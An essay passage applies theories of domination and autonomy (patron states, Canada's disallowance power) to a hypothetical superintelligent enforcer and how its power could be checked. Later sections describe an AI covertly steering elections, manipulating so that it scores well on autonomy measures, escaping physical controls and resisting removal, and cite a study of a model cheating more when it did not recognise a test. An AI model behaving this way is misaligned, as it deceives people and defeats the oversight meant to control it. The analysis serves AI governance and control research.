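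It is difficult to weight refusals by how much they mattered to the patron, because a patron that wanted its client to look independent could complain loudly about refusals it did not mind. Actions with serious consequences, such as cutting aid or recalling an ambassador, are better evidence than complaints. If a patron responded to a refusal in this way, it probably cared about the issue, and if the client still held out, its refusal was probably genuine.

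### Indirect rule

A patron can avoid most refusals by influencing who governs. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake describes an arrangement in which a group inside the client state adopts policies the dominant state prefers, and the dominant state supports the group in return. He traces it through American relations with the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. He argues that indirect rule is more likely when the dominant state has large specific assets at risk and the costs of governing are low.

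The group that takes the least effort to support is usually one that already wants roughly what the patron wants. Suppose a patron prefers level 3 of some policy, while most of a country's people prefer 7. One party also prefers 7, and another prefers 4. If the party that prefers 7 governs, it will refuse many of the patron's demands. If the patron helps the other party into power, the patron will have little left to ask for. The new government can follow its own wishes and still rarely disagree with the patron. This is Case C of the ten towns, in which the enforcer influenced who became leader.

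Savage's *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations* argues that local leaders who do not already agree with the patron often accept such an arrangement to stay in power. In the early 1990s Eduard Shevardnadze, Georgia's new leader, faced an uprising by supporters of the president his allies had overthrown. He accepted Russian military bases and joined the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russian-led group of former Soviet republics. In return, Russia helped him defeat the rebels, though it continued to support separatists in two other parts of Georgia.

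Savage finds that leaders are most willing to give up sovereignty where holding power brings the greatest economic rewards. Shevardnadze kept his position, so his bargain would score quite well on a measure based only on the ruler's wishes. But Georgia lost control over part of its territory and its security policy.

A patron that chooses a client state's leaders may still not be obeyed. The United States backed Hamid Karzai as Afghanistan's leader in 2001, but his government left many American requests unfulfilled. Leaders also need allies at home, and a patron may misjudge what a candidate will do in office. A dominant authority that could predict people's behaviour more accurately would make fewer of these mistakes, so observers would see fewer refusals.

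### Detecting selection

One way to detect indirect rule is to compare government policy with what the population wants. If *v* is the level that the typical citizen wants, *e* is the level the patron wants and *x* is the actual policy, a simple measure is

*q* = (*x* − *v*) / (*e* − *v*)

The value of *q* is 0 when policy matches the population's wishes and 1 when it matches the patron's. In the two-party example, the supported party sets policy at 4, so *q* is (4 − 7)/(3 − 7), or 0.75.

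A high *q* does not prove indirect rule, because governments ignore their people for many reasons, including pressure from business and the ordinary habits of dictatorship. The investigator should compare the client with similar countries that have no patron and check whether *q* rose after the patron's support began. The measure also fails if the patron has changed what the population wants.

Lake finds that indirect rule has fuelled anti-Americanism, as we would expect if governments followed American wishes against those of their people. But hostility to a patron can have other causes, such as a war elsewhere, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of policies and wishes.

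The comparison can also show that a government that looks like a puppet is not one. Guillermo Endara was the opposition's candidate in Panama's presidential election of May 1989, and independent counts showed him winning by a wide margin before Noriega annulled it. He became president that December in a ceremony on an American military base, as the American invasion was about to begin. The ceremony alone would suggest that the United States chose him. In 1994 Panamanians elected a president from Noriega's old party, and the United States accepted the result.

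An investigator should look at the candidates who did not reach office as well as those who did. In October 1961, a few months before Finland's presidential election, the Soviet Union called for military consultations under a treaty between the two countries. Several Finnish parties had united behind Olavi Honka to defeat President Urho Kekkonen, whom Moscow trusted. Honka withdrew in November, and Kekkonen won easily. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union mainly wanted to influence the election or was more concerned about West Germany and the Berlin crisis. Either way, a study of how often Kekkonen refused Soviet requests after the election would miss how Soviet pressure had affected who was in a position to refuse them.

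Another test is whether a client's leaders change their position when the patron's wishes change. Suppose the patron in the two-party example moves from level 3 to level 6. Leaders who sincerely prefer 4 will stay there and begin to refuse requests, while leaders who adopted 4 in exchange for support will move towards 6. The patron may also switch its support to another group, so a new government soon after a change in the patron's policy is a warning sign.

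East Germany's communist government had also depended on Soviet support since its foundation. When Mikhail Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet system in the 1980s, Erich Honecker's government refused to follow, and in November 1988 it stopped distributing the Soviet magazine *Sputnik*. Its earlier agreement with Moscow had evidently been more than obedience, though Honecker also had good reason to fear that he would lose his job if East Germany reformed. The government still did not represent East Germans, who held mass protests against it in the autumn of 1989.

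## Whether an unused power to intervene takes autonomy away

Suppose there are two versions of Case A. In both, an enforcer has held the towns to level 8 for fifty years. In the first version, the enforcer could lower the limit to 2 tomorrow if it wanted to. In the second, it can't change the limit unless seven of the ten towns agree. The levels the towns choose, the removal share and the record of interventions are the same in both. Republican political philosophers still hold that the towns are less free in the first version, even if the enforcer never lowers the limit.

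### The kindly master

Republicanism in this sense is a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave or gives him an unwelcome order, so the slave spends his days as he likes. But the law allows the master to beat or sell him at any time. Republicans think the slave is unfree even while the master stays kind, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference.

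In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit holds that you have freedom as non-domination in a choice to the extent that nobody has a power of arbitrary interference in it, meaning an ability to interfere intentionally without your permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it and bluffing. An enforcer that deliberately led the towns in Case B to believe the limit was 4 would therefore be interfering with them.

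The argument has five steps:

1. A person is free in a choice only if every option is open to her, whichever one she prefers.
2. The options must also stay open if other people change their minds about what she should do.
3. Someone with an uncontrolled power to interfere could close an option whenever he wanted.
4. While he has that power, her options are open only because of his goodwill.
5. She is therefore not free, even if he never interferes.

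The first step of the argument is Pettit's point that a prisoner does not become free by coming to like his cell. The second step applies the same reasoning to the jailer's wishes, so that a person does not become free just because someone with power over him chooses not to interfere. Most critics reject this second step.

Pettit gives a political version of the kindly master. A benevolent despot or colonial government might protect its subjects so well that none of them had reason to fear another, but it would still be under no pressure to keep treating them well.

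Pettit's solution is for the people subject to a power to control it. Citizens must impose terms on the state that everyone who accepts the others as equals can go along with, and officials who break those terms must face opposition and dismissal. Officials can still have discretion within the terms. The state does not have to do what each citizen wants, since citizens disagree, but Pettit thinks majority rule is not enough because it can leave permanent minorities under an alien will.

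He offers two tests. People pass the "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A state passes the "tough-luck test" if citizens who lose from a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, can reasonably attribute their loss to bad luck rather than to a hostile or biased will.

Pettit applies the same ideal to whole peoples, who should be free from domination by other states and international agencies. An enforcer that no one controlled would dominate every state under it, even if it kept faithfully to its mandate.

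### Two Cold War alliances

Scholars of international relations often classify hierarchies between states by how far they rest on consent or coercion. Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, argues that domination is a better criterion. Under domination, the weaker state's freedom depends on the stronger state's inclinations, and the weaker state can't leave peacefully by its own choice. Without domination, the stronger state has something like a power of attorney. It may use coercion, but only for an agreed goal, and the weaker state can end the arrangement by withdrawing or letting it expire.

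Lanoszka applies this to the Cold War. The Soviet Union's allies in central and eastern Europe kept whatever freedom they had only as long as Moscow allowed it, while the United States respected its western European allies' autonomy by agreement.

The difference between the Warsaw Pact and NATO was clearest when members tried to withdraw. Hungary announced on 1 November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did. The treaties would have been a poor guide to this difference, because both allowed members to withdraw after twenty years.

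The contrast is not perfect. Albania quit the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and the Soviet Union did not invade, perhaps because Albania shared no border with another member and had Chinese support. In 1956 the United States used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, although the NATO treaty gave it no authority to do so. Both cases suggest that domination comes in degrees, and that a stronger state can be restrained in some areas but not others.

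### Is a small probability enough?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, argue that an unused power reduces freedom only in proportion to the probability of its use. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours and could easily rule them, but has no wish to and lives quietly in the hills. Kramer denies that the giant makes his neighbours less free, as long as he is very unlikely to try to rule them.

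Carter and Kramer can still explain why most slaves with mild masters are unfree, because they count combinations of actions as well as single ones. A slave may be able to travel and to speak his mind, but he can't do both if his master would keep him at home for speaking his mind. Pettit replies that if only the probability of interference matters, a slave can make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer answer that a slave who has to flatter has lost every combination of actions that does not include flattery. This is a good answer if the master needs flattery, but not if he is kind regardless. In that case, Carter and Kramer accept that the master's power takes away little of the slave's freedom.

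We can state the disagreement using two probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that an enforcer tries to exceed its mandate in a given year, and *s* the probability that such an attempt succeeds.

| Enforcer | *a*: it tries | *s*: the attempt succeeds | *a* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well disposed, unchecked | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Less well disposed, checked | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

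Carter and Kramer care about the product, so they would rate the two enforcers about equally. Pettit cares mainly about *s* and would much prefer the second.

On Carter and Kramer's view, an enforcer that will almost certainly keep to its mandate takes almost no freedom from the towns beyond what the mandate forbids. But small annual risks add up if the enforcer is permanent. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one successful abuse is about 1% over a century and 9.5% over a thousand years. An abuse could also affect every town at once, and possibly none would recover.

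Even someone who rejects Pettit's definition of freedom also has a practical reason to pay attention to *s*. Estimating *a* means judging what the enforcer is like inside, but outsiders can estimate *s* partly by inspecting institutions, for example by checking who has to approve an intervention and what happens if they refuse.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny objects that the mere possibility of interference cannot be what matters, because nobody could ever be free of it. If nine towns together are strong enough to protect a tenth from a bully, they are also strong enough to bully it. Any arrangement that guards against one power relies on other people who could combine to misuse their own power.

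Republicans can reply that a crowd that might combine does not yet dominate anyone. Pettit holds that domination can exist only between agents, whether individuals or organised bodies. This reply has some force, though it makes freedom depend on how hard it is for others to organise. Kolodny's objection is also a weaker defence of an enforcer than of a crowd, because an enforcer is already a single agent and doesn't need to persuade anyone to join it.

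Kolodny thinks the real wrong in having a master is being inferior to another person in a social hierarchy. It is unclear whether a machine could make people inferior in this way, but a small group that built or directed the machine could. On his view, it would therefore matter a great deal whether such a group existed.

Christian List and Laura Valentini defend a position between the liberal and republican ones in *Freedom as Independence* (2016). They agree with Pettit that freedom requires options to stay open across a range of possible circumstances. Unlike him, they hold that interference reduces freedom even when it is just or when the people subject to it control it. On their view, a fair law still makes people less free to do what it forbids, although the loss may be worth it.

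| | Does an unchecked power reduce freedom if nobody uses it? | Does a ban on plagues reduce freedom if the towns control the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and Kramer | Only in proportion to the probability of use | Yes |
| Pettit | Yes | No |
| List and Valentini | Yes | Yes, though it may be justified |

On List and Valentini's view, the towns would lose some freedom even under the best enforcer, and much more under one that left their schools alone only by choice. A very stable enforcer might pass if we consider only small changes in its outlook, but if we also consider that it could become hostile, only outside checks can protect the towns.

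### Canada's power to annul provincial laws

Canada's provinces have been subject to such a power since 1867. The constitution's disallowance power lets the federal cabinet annul any provincial law within a year of receiving a copy. Department of Justice Canada's *Memorandum on Dominion Power of Disallowance of Provincial Legislation* (1937) concludes from court judgments that in law the power is "absolute and unrestricted" and covers even laws on subjects that only the provinces can legislate on.

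In the debates of 1865, before the federal government had the power to disallow provincial laws, Canadians argued about how it would affect autonomy. Christopher Dunkin said it made real provincial autonomy impossible. Antoine-Aimé Dorion predicted that a party beaten in a province would ask its friends in the federal government to disallow laws that most people in the province wanted. Supporters thought minorities needed the protection, and John Sanborn called it an extreme and "almost revolutionary" power that governments would not commonly use. In 1874 Dorion, by then minister of justice, advised the governor general to refuse assent to a Manitoba bill under the related power of reservation, which lets a governor hold a bill for a higher authority to decide.

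Cabinets have almost certainly used disallowance 112 times, though some sources give 121, which looks like 112 with two digits reversed by mistake. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?* (2019) gives 121. Dalwood's *Original Powers* repeats that total, but its figures by period, taken from the legal scholar Richard Albert, add up to 112. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* also gives 112. The Justice Department counted 100 up to 1924, which leaves a plausible 12 for 1937 to 1943.

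| Period | Provincial laws disallowed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1867–1896 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 1896–1920 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 1920–1943 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Since 1943 | 0 | 0 |

Even at its height, disallowance affected a small share of laws. *The Constitution of Canada* reports that the provinces passed about 6,000 Acts between 1867 and 1882, and according to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, 31 had been disallowed by then. That is about one in 190, close to the rate at which American officials later objected to changes in voting rules.

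The early cabinets annulled laws they thought unjust as well as those they thought unconstitutional. In 1881 Ontario gave everyone the right to float logs past private improvements on rivers for a reasonable toll. John A. Macdonald, the prime minister, had the law annulled because it seemed "to take away the use of his property from one person". Ontario passed it again and the cabinet annulled it again. Ontario kept trying, and in 1884 the cabinet let it stand.

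From the late 1890s, federal ministers increasingly let the courts decide questions about a province's powers and let the province's voters judge whether its laws were fair. The Justice Department links the change to judgments by the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, which had ruled that provinces were supreme over the subjects assigned to them. David Mills, minister of justice in 1901, wrote that the federal government was not concerned with the policy of an Ontario law, even if the law was unfair.

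### The surprise of 1937

At the start of 1937, cabinets had not used the power to disallow provincial Acts since 1924. In *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, Forsey (1938) recalls that many people assumed it would soon be obsolete. On 30 March 1937 the minister of justice, Ernest Lapointe, told the House of Commons that he did not think the central government could use it in a federation like Canada. That August the same government disallowed three Acts from Alberta, where the new Social Credit party was trying to take control of banking.

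This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes an unused power is safe. The power had gone unused for thirteen years because no province had done anything the cabinet considered intolerable, and the minister responsible was wrong about his own government. If the chance of a disallowance were the same every year, thirteen years without one would be compatible with an annual chance as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Even the 83 years since 1943 only lower that ceiling to about 3.5%.

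The federal cabinet last used the power in 1943, when it annulled an Alberta law that barred land sales to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Christian group that farms communally. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, the cabinet acted because it considered enemy aliens a federal matter in wartime, not because it wanted to defend either group's rights.

### Has convention ended the power?

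Much of Canada's constitution consists of conventions, unwritten rules that politicians treat as binding. Albert argues that disallowance has lost its force through desuetude, meaning long, conscious disuse and public rejection. He cites a Senate committee that called the power "incompatible with a genuine federation" in 1980. Peter Hogg, a leading constitutional scholar, thought that convention had probably nullified the power.

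James Ross Hurley, another scholar of the constitution, disagreed, arguing that a convention needs the acceptance of everyone it affects. The provinces said the power had lapsed, but federal governments consistently refused to agree. Pierre Trudeau, then prime minister, said in 1975 that he would use the power only in rare cases.

Dalwood adds evidence from the negotiations over Canada's Charter of Rights. A package of reforms in 1971 would have abolished disallowance, but Quebec rejected it. In 1981 the provinces insisted on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override certain Charter rights, and Trudeau withdrew his offer to give up disallowance. Politicians therefore kept the power knowingly, which is good evidence that there was no settled convention against using it at the time, though it has gone unused for another 45 years.

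The Supreme Court held in 1938 that the power was in full force, and in 1981 that it was still legally available but had fallen into disuse. In 1986 it said this had happened because the courts had become the "ultimate umpires" of the federation. Even if Albert and Hogg are right that a convention now bars using the power, that protection may be weaker than it sounds. The Court also held in 1981 that judges can recognise a convention but can't enforce it, so a cabinet that broke this convention might suffer politically while its order stood.

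Recent events are better evidence than the quiet years, because they gave the cabinet a reason to act. In June 2019 Quebec banned some public workers from wearing religious symbols, and critics called for disallowance. The cabinet let the one-year period for disallowing the law expire. In 2024 Dalwood urged the cabinet to annul provincial laws on transgender children, without success. Quebec and Alberta have kept passing laws that they know Ottawa dislikes. Provinces that feared disallowance would be more careful, so these two seem to pass Pettit's eyeball test in their dealings with the cabinet.

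For Carter and Kramer, the power therefore takes almost nothing from the provinces today. Pettit's definition gives a less certain answer. The cabinet needs no one's permission, but he treats interference without penalty or opposition as the extreme case of domination, and a Canadian cabinet would face plenty of both. Most Canadians would find it odd to call Quebec a dominated province because of a clause last used in 1943. If that intuition is right, a province's autonomy depends on the obstacles a hostile cabinet would meet, which an investigator can try to measure.

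### What makes a dormant power harmless

Political risk is the main obstacle to disallowing provincial laws in Canada. The columnist Chantal Hébert called disallowance the "nuclear option" because of how angry Quebecers would be. A party that wants to govern Canada can't easily ignore a province that elects 78 of the 343 members of the House of Commons. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019) records that early cabinets used disallowance heavily against Manitoba and British Columbia. In 1887 those two provinces had 11 of the 215 seats between them. One measure of political risk is therefore the share of the authority's support that comes from the local actors it would overrule.

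A patron might hold back because it fears a rival power or bad publicity, but that doesn't give its client control over it. The client is safe only while those outsiders stay interested. To meet Pettit's condition, the local actors must themselves be able to penalize the patron for intervening.

Rival institutions can reduce a dominant authority's reasons to intervene or limit its power to do so. Courts that strike down unconstitutional provincial laws do only the first, by giving the cabinet less reason to annul those laws. They also replace disallowance only partly, because the notwithstanding clause can shut them out. The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court largely upheld Quebec's 2019 law in a decision on how governments can use the clause. The Government of Alberta welcomed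 the decision as a victory for elected legislatures in *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause* (2026). Dalwood argues that disallowance becomes legitimate precisely where the clause shuts the courts out, so the ruling strengthened the provinces against judges without weakening her case for federal intervention.

The second way is to require other bodies to approve an intervention. If *m* bodies must all approve it, and each would approve an abuse with probability *p*, then

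*s* = *p*ᵐ

With three bodies and a *p* of 0.1, an abuse succeeds one time in a thousand if the bodies decide independently. If all three rely on the same adviser, or the authority chose their members, they may approve together, and *s* could be close to 0.1. Disallowance needs only the cabinet, so it lacks this protection.

A power is limited if local actors can leave before the authority uses it against them. Canadian provinces have only partial protection of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a province can't secede on its own, but that a clear vote to leave would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Alberta held a separation referendum on 19 October 2026, which failed (Climenhaga, 2026, *UCP victory claim in Quebec's Supreme Court Notwithstanding Clause case*). The Centre for Constitutional Studies considers unilateral secession the one situation in which a cabinet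 might still use disallowance, so an attempt to leave without agreement could itself prompt the use of that power.

The table turns these obstacles into things an observer could record, with disallowance as the example.

| Condition | What to measure | Canadian disallowance |
|---|---|---|
| Political cost | Share of the authority's support that the affected actors supply; what it lost after past interventions | High for Quebec, lower for small provinces |
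| Approval by others | Number of independent bodies that must agree, and how often they have refused | None beyond the cabinet |
| Review | Share of challenges that succeed, time to reversal, and whether the authority obeys | Courts have treated the power as unrestricted in law |
| Exit | Time and cost of leaving; what happened to those who tried | By negotiation after a clear vote |
| Limits on scope and time | Which subjects the power covers, and when it lapses | Any provincial law, but only for one year |
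| Control | Whether local actors can set off these checks themselves | Partly, through federal elections |

The best evidence for any of these conditions is an occasion when the authority wanted to intervene and could not, or intervened and had to back down. A court that has never ruled against the authority might be a strong check that the authority respects, or a weak one that it has no reason to fear. Ontario's repeated passing of its law on rivers is better evidence than any number of years without conflict, because the province prevailed even after the cabinet had used its power to intervene.

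A town under a worldwide enforcer would have nowhere to go, so the nearest substitute for exit is expiry, which Lanoszka also accepts as a way out of a hierarchy. The enforcer's mandate would lapse on a fixed date unless the towns renewed it, so they could end it by doing nothing instead of having to organise a revolt. But expiry protects them only if the enforcer loses its actual ability to intervene on that date, for example because other people control the computers it runs on. If it loses only its legal permission, *s* stays at 1 and the towns depend on its goodwill, as the slave depends on his master's.

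## Measuring autonomy when the enforcer is a superintelligence

People ran every authority in the cases so far. Congress, the Soviet Politburo and Canada's federal cabinet had far more power than the bodies beneath them, but they were not much cleverer, and they left minutes, orders and letters for others to study. A superintelligent enforcer would have at least as much power and would understand its towns far better than they understood it, which would make every sign of autonomy harder to interpret.

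### Interventions that leave little trace

A machine singleton of the kind Bostrom describes, hardly noticed by the people living under it, might never do anything that looks like an intervention. For example, it could prevent a plague by delaying one shipment of laboratory equipment, which the laboratory would mistake for an ordinary courier delay.

Even a complete record of the enforcer's actions could mislead, because an enforcer can have total control while doing very little. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines a powerful AI that wants a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives them $250. On one view, the person earned 99.975% of the money. On another, their efforts made no difference, because the AI would have made up any shortfall. Yudkowsky leans towards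 the second view. He thinks an AI that gave the person $1,000,000 regardless of what they earned would have helped more but interfered less.

| The person earns | Top-up AI gives | Total | Flat-gift AI gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

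In the last row, an auditor who added up the gifts would rate the top-up AI as 4,000 times less intrusive. But with that AI, the person can't influence the total, so their empowerment over the total is 0 bits. One reader of the essay suggested that what matters is how the AI would have acted if the person had put in more or less effort, which a list of past actions doesn't show.

### Steering before anyone disagrees

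Suppose the enforcer predicts that a town will vote next year for level 9, above the true limit of 8. It could wait for the vote and overrule it. It could also act now by sending the council an accurate but one-sided report on accidents elsewhere, recommending films and school lessons that make residents more cautious, or helping a cautious candidate become mayor.

Human patrons have often helped friendly politicians into office, but clumsily. A machine that predicted people well might need to do very little. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and so the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A machine that knew which voters were undecided might decide an election that close by sending them a few hundred truthful messages.

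If the enforcer arranged for a new mayor who wanted what it wanted, an investigator would find no request, refusal or threat. Historians know what the Politburo said about Poland because someone took notes, but a superintelligence could plan the change of mayor without leaving any record that people could read.

### Measures the enforcer can shape

Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge its record. He also sees a regress, because people need good measures to evaluate the machine independently, but the machine may be the only one that can tell whether a measure captures what people care about.

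The ten towns show how this could go wrong even if all the data are accurate. Suppose they start in Case B, where they wrongly believe the limit is 4. The slope of their levels on their present wishes is 0.28, and the removal share is 0.6. If the enforcer announces the true limit of 8, the towns move to Case A, and the figures improve to 0.85 and 0.2. If it instead persuades the six most ambitious towns to want level 4, they move to Case C, and the figures reach perfect scores of 1 and 0. An enforcer that tried to score well on these two measures would therefore have a reason to prefer manipulation to honesty.

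Some current models act differently when they recognise a test. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Knowing what a test is for may matter more than knowing that it is one. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling agents about an evaluation did not significantly change their performance, but stating its objective changed it substantially. If a measure of autonomy were published, the enforcer would know its objective too.

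### No comparison group and no safe removal

Researchers could estimate the effect of ending preclearance because much of the United States had never been under it. A single global enforcer would leave no place outside its authority to use as a comparison. Observers could still compare different years, but Rost warns that a superintelligence's interventions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. After fifty years without war, countries would have different armies, borders and industries, so data from before the peace would be a poor guide to what their governments would choose now.

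It might be impossible to remove the enforcer to see what changes, since a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its own supremacy. Removing it might also be a terrible idea, because if it had been preventing wars and engineered plagues, even a short absence could cause more deaths than the experiment could justify. A usable test would have to be small and reversible.

### Rost's six dimensions

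Rost asks whether any arrangement could keep a superintelligent machine answerable to the people under it. His test case is a "bounded superintelligent authority", a machine with a limited constitutional mandate that people can revoke and must periodically renew. The machine is far more capable than any human institution across a broad range of matters relevant to government, and its mandate might be to monitor existential risks or check compliance with treaties.

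He also assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate. He thinks that if it doesn't, questions about how to govern it are moot.

Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions, and tries each one first on an institution that already exists.

| Dimension | Question | Existing example | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the governed assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Needs new theory |
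| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it justify itself and penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and direct what it does? | European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design might work |
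| Resilience | Does the rest of government keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design might work |

Some existing institutions fail this test. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a program that predicts reoffending, with warnings attached, although its developer kept its workings secret. The Roman dictatorship did better. The Senate could grant one man full power in an emergency for up to six months, and Cincinnatus, in the classic story, resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and still had to live among them.

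### Why the checks fail together

A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. Rost argues that checks stop compensating for one another when the authority is far more capable than its overseers, because the overseers can't judge its justifications, recognise poor performance or tell when to contest a decision. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate the authority for themselves, so all three fail at the same time.

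A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the probability that the overseers understand what the authority is doing. If they understand it, each of three checks independently misses an abuse one time in ten. If they don't, all three miss it. The probability that an abuse gets through is then

*c* × 0.1³ + (1 − *c*)

When *c* is 1, one abuse in a thousand gets through. When *c* is 0.99, about one in ninety does, and when *c* is 0.5, about one in two does. Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely changes the last figure, so better safeguards would have to work even when the overseers do not understand the machine.

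### Limits of scope and the problem of domination

Rost expects the machine's mandate to grow in three ways. Legislatures that see it perform well may lawfully hand it more work. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because the intervention succeeded. And since real problems span several areas of policy, it will keep finding reasons to act outside its assigned area.

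He considers these problems hard but familiar. A constitution can make it difficult to transfer powers, lawmakers can write rules for emergencies in advance, and an independent body can decide boundary disputes. His optimism is a little surprising, because that body would have to judge arguments from a machine far cleverer than its members. The body's job would be easier if the boundaries concerned visible actions. For example, a court can find out whether a machine closed a school even if it can't follow the machine's reasons.

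Rost thinks domination is a different sort of problem. Republican theorists hold that an uncontrolled power to interfere takes away people's freedom even if the power is never used. Their usual remedy is for citizens to reform the institution that has the power, by rewriting its mandate or replacing its officials. But if the power comes from the gap in ability, these reforms leave the gap in place. Rost concludes that political theory has no account yet of what it would mean for people to control an agent that far outperforms them.

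### Testing Rost's assumptions

Rost's argument about domination assumes that superior ability brings power. A brilliant adviser with no access to weapons, money or computers would dominate people much less than the enforcer would. Designers could try to keep the machine in that position by giving people control of its electricity and requiring human staff to carry out its decisions. Rost would answer that a superintelligence could get around such limits, perhaps by persuading the staff, in which case no design would be enough. Domination is partly a design problem if physical control can hold against a cleverer opponent, but nobody has demonstrated such control over a machine that capable.

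He also assumes a single machine, and acknowledges that several with different objectives might check one another. Having several would also help with measurement. If two enforcers had different mandates in different regions, researchers could again compare groups. But machines with similar training might share the same blind spots, or agree on a common policy, and the towns would in practice face one enforcer.

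The most important assumption is that people could not follow the machine's reasoning. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand. Better tools could fix opacity, and he admits that legitimacy would need no new theory if opacity turned out to be the real problem. Current research mostly concerns opacity. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report signs that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. The evidence comes from two imperfect proxies: how well models reason without writing out their steps, and how well they can control what they write.

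Rost expects the machine to be incomprehensible because restricting it to reasoning that humans can follow would remove much of its advantage. This seems too strong, since a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone could have thought of it, and a machine's advantage could lie in finding answers that people can then verify. Verification works less well for predictions, such as a claim that a research project would have led to a plague. For such cases, Rost suggests limiting the machine to areas where people can judge it by results.

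A critic might also object that the machine was bound to fail because Rost tests it against democratic theories that assume humans govern humans. Rost replies that the same six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the dimensions can distinguish between human arrangements, but not that any superintelligence could have passed. The standard is also severe. Failing one dimension is enough to reject a proposal, yet Rost concedes that real institutions don't fully meet all six. Someone choosing between an enforcer and a high risk of catastrophe might accept an arrangement that fails one or two.

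### Records from before the enforcer

Before creating an enforcer, governments could record what people want and how they govern themselves. Earlier preferences are needed to detect Case C. The record should include surveys, secret ballots, budgets, losing candidates, proposals that councils rejected, and how quickly opinions were already changing.

The enforcer must not be able to rewrite the record later. Archivists could keep paper copies in many places and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form, and it could also help protect the record.

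Such a record loses value with time. If one town in five would have changed its preferred level each decade even without the enforcer, about half the towns would still hold their original preference after thirty years, and about one in ten after a century. Nobody could blame the enforcer for a change in any particular town. A pattern across towns would remain useful as evidence for longer, because ordinary changes of mind would be unlikely to bring six towns to the same level unless the towns had copied one another or lived through the same event. Old surveys also don't cover technologies that nobody had imagined when the surveys were taken.

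### A public log and outside auditors

A law could require the enforcer to publish every intervention, with the date, the town and the part of its mandate that justified it. The law would have to count warnings, gifts, advice and contact with candidates as interventions, or the record would miss the early steering that matters most. For cases like the $250 gift, the enforcer could also file a sealed statement beforehand, describing how it would respond to each choice a town might make. Auditors could later open these statements and compare them with what the enforcer did.

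Towns could keep their own list of interventions to check the enforcer's log. Suppose the log contains 40 interventions, the towns' list contains 30, and 24 appear in both. The towns noticed 24 of the 40 logged interventions, or 60%. If they noticed the same share of all interventions, there were 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. But it assumes that an intervention missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. If the enforcer left some interventions out of its log and also hid them from the towns, the estimate would be too low.

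Someone other than the enforcer should also measure autonomy. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a modest present-day version. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to judge how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Checking the tests is a good idea because a bad measure can give reassuring results for years. But auditors who enter by agreement depend on the host for access, and auditors of a superintelligence might depend on it for their software and information too.

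Auditors could make the measures harder for the enforcer to shape by drawing a few at random from a long public list after each period ended. The enforcer would then have to do well on the whole list. This would not help if every measure on the list shared the same flaw, as the slope on present wishes and the removal share do.

### Withdrawing at random

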